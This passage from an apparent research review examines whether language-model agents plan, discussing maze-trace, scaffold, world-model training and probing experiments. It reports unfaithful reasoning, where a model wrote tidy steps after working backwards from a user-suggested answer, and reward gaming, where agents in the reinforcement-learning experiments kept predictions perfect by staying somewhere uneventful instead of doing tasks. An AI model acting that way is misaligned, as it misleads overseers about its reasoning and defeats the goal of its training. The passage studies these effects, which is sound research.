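A model trained on the corridor mazes without records solved only 10%. Training on records thus helped greatly, even when they described the wrong maze. Reinforcement learning also made the cave model better at finding paths while its records became less valid. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the search written before it was sound.

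The length of the records was no better a guide. Models trained on complicated mazes sometimes wrote extremely long records for a grid without walls, which A* would solve with very little work.

It is unclear how irrelevant records help. Valmeekam and colleagues found that accuracy dipped when they swapped only some of the records and recovered as they swapped more, so a consistent pattern may matter more than a truthful one. In *Position*, Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the text works like an addition to the prompt that makes the right answer more likely. The extra tokens also let the model do more computation, as did the lists of numbers that improved Gemini's answers to multi-step questions. The models with swapped records must have found their paths mainly in their activations, because the text contained no search of the maze they were solving. This unexpectedly supports latent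 planning, although it doesn't show whether the models compared alternative routes.

The experiment does not show that written reasoning is generally irrelevant. The researchers taught the swapped models to write records with no useful information, so using the content would not have helped those models. Models trained on correct records may still use it. The validity test was also strict, since one illegal step invalidated an entire record. These networks had about 380 million parameters and learned only mazes, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning on many subjects can learn to write whatever text helps it perform its tasks.

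In Gandhi's placeholder experiment, by contrast, empty text of the same length did not help, but attempts at the actual problem did, even if they ended in a wrong answer. It seems that neither correct content nor a particular style is always necessary, and that what the text contributes depends on the task and the training.

### Whether the text reflects what drove the answer

Even useful text can mislead a reader about how the model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two properties of reasoning. Reasoning is verifiable if a reader can follow its steps to the same answer, and causally important if it reflects the process that produced the answer. According to the paper, rewarding correct answers does not guarantee either property.

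A model's written reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer. In a cosine calculation, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote steps that were easy to follow, but it had worked backwards from the answer the user suggested.

Kambhampati and colleagues cite further studies in which models' answers did not faithfully reflect their written reasoning. They also report an experiment in which showing people the reasoning, or a summary of it, increased their trust in the answer whether or not it was correct. They conclude that people should judge the solution and stop treating the written reasoning as a record of thought. That advice is sensible when a program can check the solution, as with a PDDL plan, but harder to follow when an agent proposes an action whose effects nobody can check beforehand.

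In the counting task, however, the activations changed abruptly when the written count was complete, so Kambhampati and colleagues overstate their case when they say that a model has no internal state that could change when it writes "aha". Such a change need not accompany the word "aha", but some points in the text do correspond to progress on the problem.

Editing the text can reveal which parts matter. Zhang's replacements did this on a small scale. Each new word changed what the base model wrote afterwards, so its average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. Inserting "Wait" according to fixed rules did not have the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which suppressing such words shortened responses without reducing accuracy. A word that sounds like backtracking is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for a good answer.

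These edits show that the text affects the answer, but not that the model chooses by comparing the written outcomes. For example, a replacement token could improve the result by introducing a useful formula. A more direct test would change one written evaluation, such as replacing "25 and 4 can't make 1" with "25 and 4 can make 1" in the Countdown example, and let the model continue. If it stayed with 30 + 3, the written judgement would be controlling its choice. If it corrected the error and backtracked anyway, it would be checking its options internally as well.

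### Learned habits and written steps

Search in written reasoning can be both learned and explicit. The model learns to propose, check and abandon steps from human writing, reinforcement learning or both, and these habits are stored in its weights. It can write the intermediate states in the text. The counting and loop tasks show that a model may be unable to solve a problem without writing something down.

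But a model's written reasoning doesn't have to contain its whole search. Qwen learned to reject Countdown attempts without writing why, and the maze models found paths after writing about other mazes. Written reasoning is good evidence of explicit planning only if changing a predicted outcome in the text changes the next action. That causal link matters more for the fourth mark of planning than how human the reasoning looks.

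## Agents made to simulate each action before choosing

A developer who wants predicted outcomes to decide what an agent does can write a program that enforces it. Such a scaffold calls the language model several times before every action:

1. The program asks the model to propose a few possible actions.
2. For each one, it asks the model to predict what would happen next.
3. It has the model score each predicted result by how well it serves the task.
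4. It carries out the action with the highest score, shows the model what really happened, and starts again.

In symbols, the program chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a\in A_t}\ \mathrm{score}\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(o_t,a)\bigr)$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $A_t$ is the set of proposed actions, and "sim" and "score" are calls to the model. This is the consequentialist rule with sim in place of $\hat{P}$ and score in place of $V$, except that the model usually imagines one or a few results instead of giving each possible result a probability.

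The combined system therefore has all four marks of planning, but better results may not come from the predictions, because the loop also gives the model several options, more text to read and more computation for each action.

### From number puzzles to websites

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied an early version of this method to written problems. It tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The model then rates the chance of reaching 24 from each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program continues from the five best sets.

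On 100 fairly hard games, this method solved 74%, compared with 4% when GPT-4 wrote a single chain of thought. Extra attempts explain some of the difference, since when GPT-4 wrote 100 separate chains for each game, at least one was correct in 49% of the games. The result of an equation is also certain, so the experiment shows that organised search helps but provides little evidence about predicting an environment.

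Hao, Gu and colleagues made the prediction explicit in Reasoning via Planning (RAP), introduced in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023). The same model proposes each step and predicts the resulting state. Monte Carlo tree search selects which steps to explore, concentrating its trials on the branches that have looked best so far. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), RAP improved accuracy on Blocksworld and logical reasoning. The survey also notes that RAP's reward for a step combines progress on the task with the probability the model assigns to the action. RAP can therefore choose an action partly because it is familiar, which is closer to a model-free policy than to the consequentialist rule. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), known as LATS, helped popularise tree search over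 an agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

An agent can try out real actions only where it can undo them, and it can't undo an order submitted on a shopping site. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore had the model predict the results of actions. In one example from their scaffold, WebDreamer, the candidate actions were clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. GPT-4o described how the page would change after each action, then scored each simulated sequence 1 if it completed the task, 0.5 if it was on track and 0 if it was wrong. The program averaged several such scores for each candidate. "Electronics" scored highest, with 0.8, so the agent clicked it.

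The table compares WebDreamer with a reactive agent, which acts without simulating. Gu and colleagues also tested a small Qwen model as the simulator in place of GPT-4o, both before and after training it on 3.1 million web actions and descriptions of their results.

| Success rate (%) | Reactive agent | GPT-4o simulates | Small model simulates | Same small model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
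| VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | 17.6 | 23.6 | 17.2 | 21.9 |
| Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | 26.0 | 37.0 | 31.0 | 35.0 |
| Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) | 20.2 | 25.0 | 19.2 | 24.0 |

With GPT-4o, WebDreamer completed 14, 11 and 5 more tasks than the reactive agent. On VisualWebArena, whose sites can be reset, a search that visited the real pages completed slightly more tasks than WebDreamer (26.2%) but took four to five times as long. WebDreamer did best when it simulated one step ahead, so it was not comparing long plans.

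The small model's results suggest that the quality of the predictions matters. Before training, the small model gave no benefit on two of the three benchmarks, and training restored most of the gain. The comparison with the reactive agent is less informative, because that agent also lacks the list of candidates and the scoring. Removing only the simulation wouldn't isolate the effect of prediction either, because it would also remove text about each option. A better control would replace each prediction with text about the option that doesn't predict its outcome.

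### A placebo test of simulation

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, ran the equivalent test in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores by typing commands. They used a loop like WebDreamer's and varied only the note that the model read about each candidate action before scoring it. The note was the model's own simulation, the game's actual reply, or one of several placebos. One placebo was neutral filler as long as the simulation, and another stated the action's purpose without predicting its result.

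The researchers tested three open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, on 1,590 decisions taken from 267 games. Each decision offered four actions, one of which was impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had left. The model rated each action from 1 to 9. To avoid ties, the researchers scored each action by averaging the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. If a model gave 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the score would be 7.4.

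The classical planner Fast Downward graded the choices. It used the full state of the game, including the location of every object, to calculate the shortest plan for finishing the task after each action. A choice was correct if no other candidate action left a shorter plan. Random guessing would be correct about 26% of the time.

| Note beside each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
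| None (% correct) | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral filler (change in points) | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Purpose of the action | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Model's own simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Simulations swapped between actions | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True success or failure reversed | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| True result | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

Giving the models the true results of actions raised their accuracy by 8 to 11 points, while having them simulate the results themselves changed it by at most 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

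One of Llama's decisions shows how a simulation can do harm. The agent has to examine a CD under a desk lamp and is standing at a garbage can where it has just seen a CD. Without notes, Llama gives the best action, "take the CD", the highest score of the four, 7.34. It gives "go to the garbage can" 6.82, although the agent is already there and the game would return "Nothing happens."

In Llama's simulation of this useless move, the agent arrives at the garbage can and finds the CD. This raises the move's score to 7.47, above the score for taking the CD. When the note contains the game's actual reply, the score falls to 5.04. The score therefore depends on the predicted result, but the prediction describes the desired result instead of what would happen.

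When Chen and Chen reversed the notes, turning successes into failures and failures into successes, Qwen's rate of choosing an impossible action across all the decisions rose from 3.7% to 12.4%. This shows again that the written outcomes affect the choice, a causal link that much written reasoning has not been shown to have. Within this scaffold, the fourth mark of planning holds for the text the model reads, even though the model's own predictions add nothing.

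### Why the models' own predictions did not help

The most important thing to predict was whether an action was possible at all, and Llama often got this wrong. It described 86% of the impossible actions as succeeding, including every move to a place where the agent already was. Qwen and Gemma did so for only about a quarter of them, but their simulations were less reliable in the decisions where a warning could have changed more. They predicted failure more than 80% of the time when the scoring without notes already ranked the impossible action last, and only 62% of the time in the remaining decisions.

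Llama's accuracy rose by 5.0 points when it read simulations written by Qwen, but Qwen's accuracy fell by 3.3 points when it read Llama's. This fits WebDreamer's results, in which a better simulator improved the agent's choices.

The true results are a demanding standard, however, because they include information that no planner could have worked out from the game's rules, such as what is in a closed drawer. The gain from true results reached 18 to 21 points in the 572 decisions where the best move was to look somewhere new. When Chen and Chen hid the objects that an action revealed and left only the information about how the action worked, the gain for Qwen and Gemma shrank to about 2.5 points. Better knowledge of the game's rules could therefore have improved these models' decisions only slightly.

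It is also unclear how Qwen and Gemma got 85% of the decisions right without notes. They may have predicted each action's result in their activations, in which case a written simulation would repeat a calculation they had already done. Or they may have learned which commands usually come next in such situations. Both explanations fit the finding that the simulation and the unaided score contain much the same information.

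### Why simulation still helped over whole games

Chen and Chen then had the two larger models play 134 complete games, in which the agent proposed its own actions and had up to 40 steps. They added another placebo, a note that repeated what the agent had last seen at the place it was considering and contained no prediction.

| Games solved (%) | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 74.6 | 77.6 |
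| Scores actions without notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| Scores with purpose of each action | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| Scores with recalled observations | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| Scores with its own simulations | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Scores with true results | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Simulation increased the number of games Qwen solved from 109 to 121, about as many as it solved with the true results. Recalled observations, which involve no prediction, increased the number to 117, two thirds of that gain. The simulations had to match the actions to help. When the researchers swapped them between candidate actions, Qwen solved 102 games, fewer than it did without simulation.

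Much of the benefit came from not searching the same places again. In one game, the agent had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, Qwen visited shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, then revisited all twelve shelves and ran out of steps. With simulations, it tried likely places for a watch, found one in a drawer, and finished in 16 steps. Across all games, the share of moves that revisited a place fell from 39% to 32% with simulation. The agent's history already contained the observations, but a note presents the relevant one when the model scores the action.

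Chen and Chen conclude that the gain does not come from predicting the world, because two thirds of the target objects Qwen imagined weren't there. This seems too strong to me. Predictions that are usually wrong can still help a planner if they are right more often than the alternatives. When Qwen followed a simulation that placed the target somewhere new, it found the target 32% of the time, compared with 16% for first visits without simulation. At those rates, an agent would need about three tries on average with simulation and about six without.

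Even so, these predictions helped only a little overall. The share of all first visits that found the target rose from 16% to 19%, so the reduced repetition probably mattered more.

Gemma's results are less favourable to the scaffold. Scoring without notes did 6.7 points worse than acting directly, and simulation added back 6.0 points, so the whole loop did about as well as acting directly. Recalled observations added only 1.5 points, so the finding that memory explains most of the benefit applies only to Qwen.

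The study used one simulated household and one-step lookahead, and each model played each game once per condition. Qwen ran with its extended reasoning turned off. A model that reasons at length before acting may recall its earlier observations without a note, in which case the scaffold would help it less.

### Giving the agent a simulator as a tool

In these scaffolds, the program simulates every candidate action, whether or not that is useful. A good planner would decide for itself when to look ahead. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents choose at each step whether to act or to try the action in a simulator first.

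The study tested nine models that can process images, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, on four kinds of task, including Sokoban, crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating rooms and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate, and any failure to benefit from it came from the agent or the way the agent could use it.

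Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose for two. It fell from 40% to 36% for GPT-4o and from 35% to 27% for Llama 4 Maverick. It rose from 41% to 43% for GPT-5-mini and from 47% to 48% for GPT-5. GPT-5 improved more on two of the tasks, from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% on Sokoban, but did slightly worse at navigation. Simulating a move first should help most on these two tasks, because mistakes are irreversible on the lake and often irreversible in Sokoban.

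Forcing the models to simulate before every action hurt their performance more than letting them choose when to simulate. When they could choose, how often a model used the simulator didn't predict its success. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task and its performance fell the most, while GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks.

Most failures came from how the agents used the simulation results. Some agents kept simulating and revising their plans without making progress, while others misread the simulated outcome. Agents also tended to test a single idea and look for confirmation, when comparing simulations of several alternatives would have been more useful. The classification of failures relied on GPT-4o, so the exact proportion of each type is uncertain.

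Part of the loss may come from the experiment's rules. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated move counts towards the same step limit as a real one, so frequent simulation leaves an agent with fewer real moves. Success was also lower when agents made more simulation calls, but harder tasks may have prompted more calls. Qian and colleagues didn't test Claude or Gemini, and stronger GPT models have since appeared.

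In Chen and Chen's experiment, accurate predictions helped all three models when a program supplied the result of every candidate action, had the model score each one separately and chose the highest score. Most of Qian's agents, which had to decide what to simulate and how to use the answer, gained nothing from accurate predictions. The experiments also used different models and tasks, which could account for the difference, but the results suggest that the scaffold helps mainly by organising the comparison of candidates, the third mark of planning.

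### Training agents to predict consequences

Developers have also tried to build prediction into the model itself, so that the agent needs no outside loop. Programming suits this approach because a computer can run code and record exactly what it does. Meta's Code World Model, an open-weight model from 2025, applies it to code, and Qian and colleagues cite the model as an example of agents anticipating what a program will do before they commit to an answer. Researchers working on "early experience", also in 2025, trained agents to predict future states using data from the agents' own interactions, without a separate simulator.

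An agent can also learn the rules in words. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) had a model with 4 billion parameters play simple games without being told how they worked. The model predicted the result of each possible move, chose the most promising move, and updated a written rulebook of rules and advice after the game. Reinforcement learning on wins and losses also changed its weights. It reached success rates of 54% in Minesweeper, 84% in Sokoban and 97% on the frozen lake. An untrained model that received the correct rules reached 26% in Minesweeper, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rulebook from the effect of training. A version trained without the rulebook improved little, which is better evidence that the rulebook helped.

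Two papers from June 2026 tried different ways of moving the prediction into the weights. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained a 2B model to write a short forecast before acting, including the probability that its current plan would succeed. When they taught this format only late in training, the model wrote plausible forecasts with little connection to what happened next. They therefore first trained it on a large collection of agents' records with summaries of the future inserted, then taught the format, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward accurate forecasts. Part of the reward was

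$$R=I-(q-I)^2$$

where $q$ is the stated probability of success, and $I$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that states 0.8 earns 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails, so overconfidence is costly.

The full method averaged 50.6% on seven sets of questions that required searching for information. The same model reached 47.0% when the researchers taught forecasting only in the later stages, and 48.4% with the early-experience method. Without written forecasts, the additional early training lowered the average from 46.1% to 45.2%, so any benefit from it seems to depend on writing the forecast out.

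The forecast also covers only the plan the agent is about to follow, like calculating that the left road at the fork is worth 8 without calculating the value of the right road. Zhang and colleagues say they aren't claiming full counterfactual reasoning. To show that the forecast drives the choice, they would also need to replace it with a forecast from another problem, as Chen and Chen did with their notes.

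The other June paper leaves out forecasts when the agent runs. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, point out that reinforcement learning already produces a record of each action and what followed. Their method, PaW, uses this record to teach the model to predict the next observation while it also learns to act:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{RL}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{WM}},\qquad \lambda=1-\frac{\bar{R}}{R_{\max}}$$

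$L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the usual training objective for actions, and $L_{\mathrm{WM}}$ is the prediction error. The weight $\lambda$ depends on the average reward $\bar{R}$ for a group of attempts at the same task. If the average is three quarters of the maximum reward $R_{\max}$, the prediction error gets a weight of 0.25. If all the attempts fail, it gets a weight of 1, so the agent still has something to learn from.

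A 1.5B Qwen model's success rate rose from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The gains were usually smaller for larger models, but a 3B Llama model that had learned almost nothing from ordinary reinforcement learning on WebShop improved from 4.0% to 62.2%. At run time, the agent chooses its actions as before, without simulating anything. If the improvement comes from better knowledge of consequences, that knowledge must affect the choice through the model's activations or its written reasoning.

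### When the wrong predictions work nearly as well

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such improvements come from learning about consequences. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with a method that normally rewards a model only for predicting the next observation. One version was trained to predict the true observation. Another was trained to predict a real observation from a different moment, so it could not learn what its action had caused. For a third, a coin flip decided the reward. The researchers then tested all of them as agents on ALFWorld.

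| Training | Accurate predictions (%) | Success per attempt (%) | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at prediction but kept 89% of the gain in success. Training with random rewards kept 73%. When the prompt didn't list the valid actions, the model trained on true observations had the lowest success rate of the three, at 9.0% per attempt compared with over 14% for the others.

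All the trained models considered more alternatives in their reasoning and spent far less time repeating the same actions. Their commands failed 14% to 20% of the time, compared with 63% before training. Learning to issue valid commands and avoid repetition could account for much of the improvement. It is unclear why a model would learn either from a coin flip. Che and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5 models, so the effect might be specific to that family.

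Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found something similar when adding prediction to ordinary reinforcement learning. In one set of runs with a 4B model, success on ALFWorld was 42.9% without prediction targets, 68.6% with true targets, and 78.8% on average with shuffled or random ones. Extra training without targets gave little benefit. Many of Wang's conditions had only one run, and runs with true targets ranged from 52.1% to 68.6%, so it is less certain that shuffled or random targets work better than true ones than that they work better than none.

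Wang also tried rewarding agents directly for accurate predictions, but every run that kept this reward under the standard method failed. On ALFWorld, the agents came to predict almost perfectly but completed hardly any tasks. An agent can make its future easy to predict by going somewhere uneventful and staying there, which Wang compares to sitting in a dark room.

The cause is the scoring formula, the same one DeepSeek used, which subtracts a group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail, and two of them earn a bonus of 0.1 for better predictions. The four scores become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and they would be the same if the bonus were 0.01. Even a tiny reward for prediction therefore dominates training as long as the agent fails at the task. Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still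 gave no measurable benefit.

Lu and colleagues ran their own placebo test and got the opposite result. True observations raised success on ALFWorld from 70.0% to 77.9%, while shuffled observations raised it only to 72.2% and random words left it almost unchanged at 69.8%. They conclude that the gain depends on learning what actions cause.

The test with random words is weaker than it looks, because PaW reduces the influence of words the model can't predict. For a target word to which the model gives probability $p$, the training signal is $p(1-p)$ under Lu's method and $1-p$ under the ordinary one. At $p=0.01$, these are about 0.01 and 0.99. Random words therefore barely train the model, so this control can't rule out a general benefit from extra training of the kind Wang observed. The shuffled observations are a better control, since much of their wording is still predictable. They suggest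 that most of PaW's gain came from the true connection between action and result.

The disagreement may thus depend on the training method. But all these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly in the same household game and online shop. They show that an agent that succeeds more often after prediction training has not necessarily learned to use a world model.

### Tests of whether the planning has become the model's own

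Success with the scaffold turned off would not be enough to show that a model predicts outcomes itself. A model trained on the scaffold's choices could learn which action the scaffold usually selects in each situation. That would be a model-free policy learned from a planner, much as Leela's network learned from the moves of an earlier search.

A better test would teach the model a new consequence without teaching it how to respond. Researchers could train two copies of an agent to predict the results of actions in ALFWorld, using the same data except that the microwave heats an apple in one copy's data and ruins it in the other's. Neither copy would receive rewards or examples of how to use this information. The researchers would then ask both for a hot apple, with the scaffold off. If the first used the microwave and the second went to the stove, each would have combined a prediction with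 a goal, as the rat does when it stops pressing for food it no longer likes.

The closest existing result is discouraging. At 710 decision points, Che and colleagues compared the model trained on true observations with the one trained on mismatched observations. The first favoured the true result over a false one by a factor about 10,000 times larger than the second did, yet after reasoning the two tended to choose similar actions. However, the mismatched observations were random, so unlike a false belief about the microwave, they gave the second model no reason to prefer any particular alternative.

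If an agent passed this test without writing a forecast, researchers would still need to find out how. They could look for activations that represent the predicted results of the chosen action and a rejected one, swap them, and see whether the choice reversed. Chen and Chen could do the equivalent by editing their notes, but in a model that writes no notes, researchers first have to find where it represents the results of actions it does not take.

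## The map, goal and plan inside a navigating agent

Walled grids are convenient for looking for an agent's internal predictions, because researchers can calculate the best move from every square and know what an accurate internal map would contain. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such grids to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It compares the model's moves with the best possible ones, then looks for the map, the goal and the upcoming moves in the model's activations.

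### Finding a way through text grids

Each prompt contained a grid written as text, with one token per cell, a key to the symbols, and an instruction to find the shortest route. The model wrote out some reasoning and then chose one of four moves. Because the prompt showed the whole grid and every move had a deterministic result, the prompt supplied the world model, as it does in the star graphs.

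The researchers generated 300 grids in five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities, from an open room to a maze without loops. The model attempted each grid ten times. The researchers used A* search to identify the optimal moves.

The share of moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in mazes. A perfect score in open rooms requires no lookahead, because any step that reduces the distance to the goal is optimal. In a maze, the right move may lead away from the goal at first, so planning helps more there. The maze scores may understate what the model can do, because the researchers used its "low" reasoning setting. They chose that setting because the model otherwise failed to finish reasoning about the large, dense grids within 10,000 tokens.

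Arghal and colleagues then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows with columns, or exchanged the start and the goal, all of which left the difficulty unchanged. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy or success, so the model is unlikely to have depended on a simple habit such as preferring to move right. But a rule such as "step towards the goal unless a wall is in the way" works equally well in every orientation, so the result doesn't distinguish planning from a good model-free policy.

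The model did much worse when fog hid the cells it had not yet seen. It walked back and forth, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already found. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, also backtracked needlessly and returned to known dead ends. Its written reasoning focused on the current position and neglected earlier moves. The researchers therefore ran their main experiments on fully visible grids, where an agent doesn't need to remember or explore.

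### The pull of a useless key

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. However, the prompt included instructions to get the key, go to the door and then continue to the goal if a door blocked the path, which weakens the result as evidence of planning. The model still had to find the route, but it didn't have to work out that the key was useful.

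The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%. Of all its moves, 97.2% were optimal, and 75% of the others went towards the key. The 75% is hard to compare with chance because the paper doesn't report how many of the available wrong moves led towards the key.

In a third layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one contained a useless key. The model picked up this key in 67.3% of runs. Because the path with the key was no longer than the other, an agent that compares outcomes could use the key to break the tie. The success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

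Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games described in its training data, and that this association sometimes overrides the task. The prompt may also have contributed, since it described keys at length even when there was no door.

The comparison between the first two layouts resembles outcome devaluation. Removing the door makes the key useless, and the model's pickup rate fell from 100% to 17% without any new experience of the grid. An agent driven only by an attraction to keys would not have changed so much. However, the model could have changed its behavior by following the prompt's rule about doors, without comparing the routes with and without the key. The remaining pickups look more like a learned association, or a mistake about the route, than a choice based on outcomes.

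A better test would put a shortcut behind a locked door. The researchers could vary the distance to the key, so that fetching it sometimes shortens the whole journey and sometimes lengthens it. A planner would fetch the key only when this saved steps, while a model that had learned to fetch keys whenever it saw doors would fetch it in both cases. Replacing the key with an arbitrary symbol would show how much the tendency to fetch it comes from what the model already associates with keys.

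### Reading the map from the activations

The researchers looked for an internal map by training probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before reasoning began, and from the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Each probe took an activation and a cell's coordinates and predicted what the cell contained. A probe with one hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, was right 39.1% of the time on the same grids.

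The better probe found 83% to 99% of the goals and 72% to 100% of the agent's positions, depending on grid size, but it also labelled several neighbouring cells as the goal or the agent. The most likely cell for each was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. The probe was less accurate about walls. A map that roughly locates the goal but omits many walls is good enough for setting off in the right direction, but not for planning a route through a maze.

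The paper gives no result for the same probe on an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the 70% depends on what GPT-OSS-20B learned. Some of it may come from the coordinates, since the example grids have walls all around the edge, and these make up a third of the cells on an 11 × 11 grid.

| What the probe read | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of each cell | 75% correct | 60% correct | Not reported |
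| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps | Off by 2.7 steps | Not reported |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct | 25% |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |
| Next seven moves, all correct | 3.8% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.006% |

The distance to the goal is the closest quantity here to the value $V(s)$ in the planning formula, because a shorter distance always means a better position in these grids. After reasoning, the probe's average error fell slightly, but the probe also explained less of the variation in distance (36%, down from 40%). This is weak evidence that the model tracks how good its position is, and the researchers did not test whether it does so separately for each possible move.

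Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model acts consistently with the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid would have been right if the agent and the goal had been where the probe located them. They take this to mean that many errors come from an inaccurate map, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

There are reasons to doubt this. Two of the four moves are often optimal, so a wrong move will often be right by luck on a slightly different grid. The model's moves also fit the true grid better than the decoded map. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of moves were optimal on the true grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. Depending on grid size, 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid. Many of the errors in the map may therefore come from the probe rather than the model.

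### Reading the next ten moves

The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations at three tokens. The decoder predicted all ten moves at once, so it could not use its prediction of one move to help predict the next. The table's figures for moves come from a two-layer decoder.

Before the model reasoned, the decoder did better on sequences of five or more moves, and afterward it did better on shorter ones. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the whole route to the next step. This is plausible, since the model has almost always chosen its next move by the time it finishes reasoning. The decoder still got a third of these moves wrong, so it misses much of the information in the activations.

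The evidence for longer plans depends heavily on the baseline. The random-guessing baseline treats all four moves as equally likely at every step, but real routes contain many straight stretches. If each move repeated the previous one 70% of the time, a decoder that always predicted five moves to the right would be correct in about 6% of cases (0.25 × 0.7⁴), and one that always predicted seven in about 3%. The 70% is invented, but the resulting figures are close to the 7.3% and 3.8% that the researchers found. A decoder that knew only the first direction would do even better. The results are therefore good evidence that the activations contain the next move, but not that they contain a route with several turns.

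Arghal and colleagues point out that a four-layer decoder did no better overall than the two-layer one, which suggests that the decoder was not solving the grids itself. But a larger decoder could also have done worse because 3,000 routes were too few to train it well.

### Whether the model uses what the probes read

The researchers tested this with activation patching on pairs of 7 × 7 grids. The grids in a pair differed in the position of the agent or the goal and shared no optimal moves. The researchers copied activations from one grid's run into the other's and checked whether the model switched moves. They patched either the tokens that described the grid or the tokens from which the probes had decoded the map.

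Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once changed it, but only at the grid's tokens or immediately before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's tokens is nearly the same as showing it the other grid, and replacing everything just before the answer copies a decision it has already made, so these results don't show that the model uses an internal map or plan.

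The failures don't prove that the map is unused either. The grid remains in the prompt, so later layers and tokens can read it again and undo the edit. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, edits to the channels that hold future moves redirected the agent. There is evidence that GPT-OSS-20B represents a goal, which is the first mark of planning. But no intervention has shown that this representation affects the model's choice of move, and the experiments did not test whether the model compares moves.

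### An internal board that does affect the output

An earlier experiment on the board game Othello did show that a network uses its internal map. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They trained another copy without the games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorisation can't explain the result.

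Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the model's activations. At the best layer, the probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with at least 25.4% for an untrained network. They then edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that could never arise in a real game.

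These edits had to cover several layers in a row, because later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. This may partly explain why Arghal and colleagues saw no effect from intervening on single layers. They did not try the equivalent experiment, which would change only the goal's decoded position across several consecutive layers.

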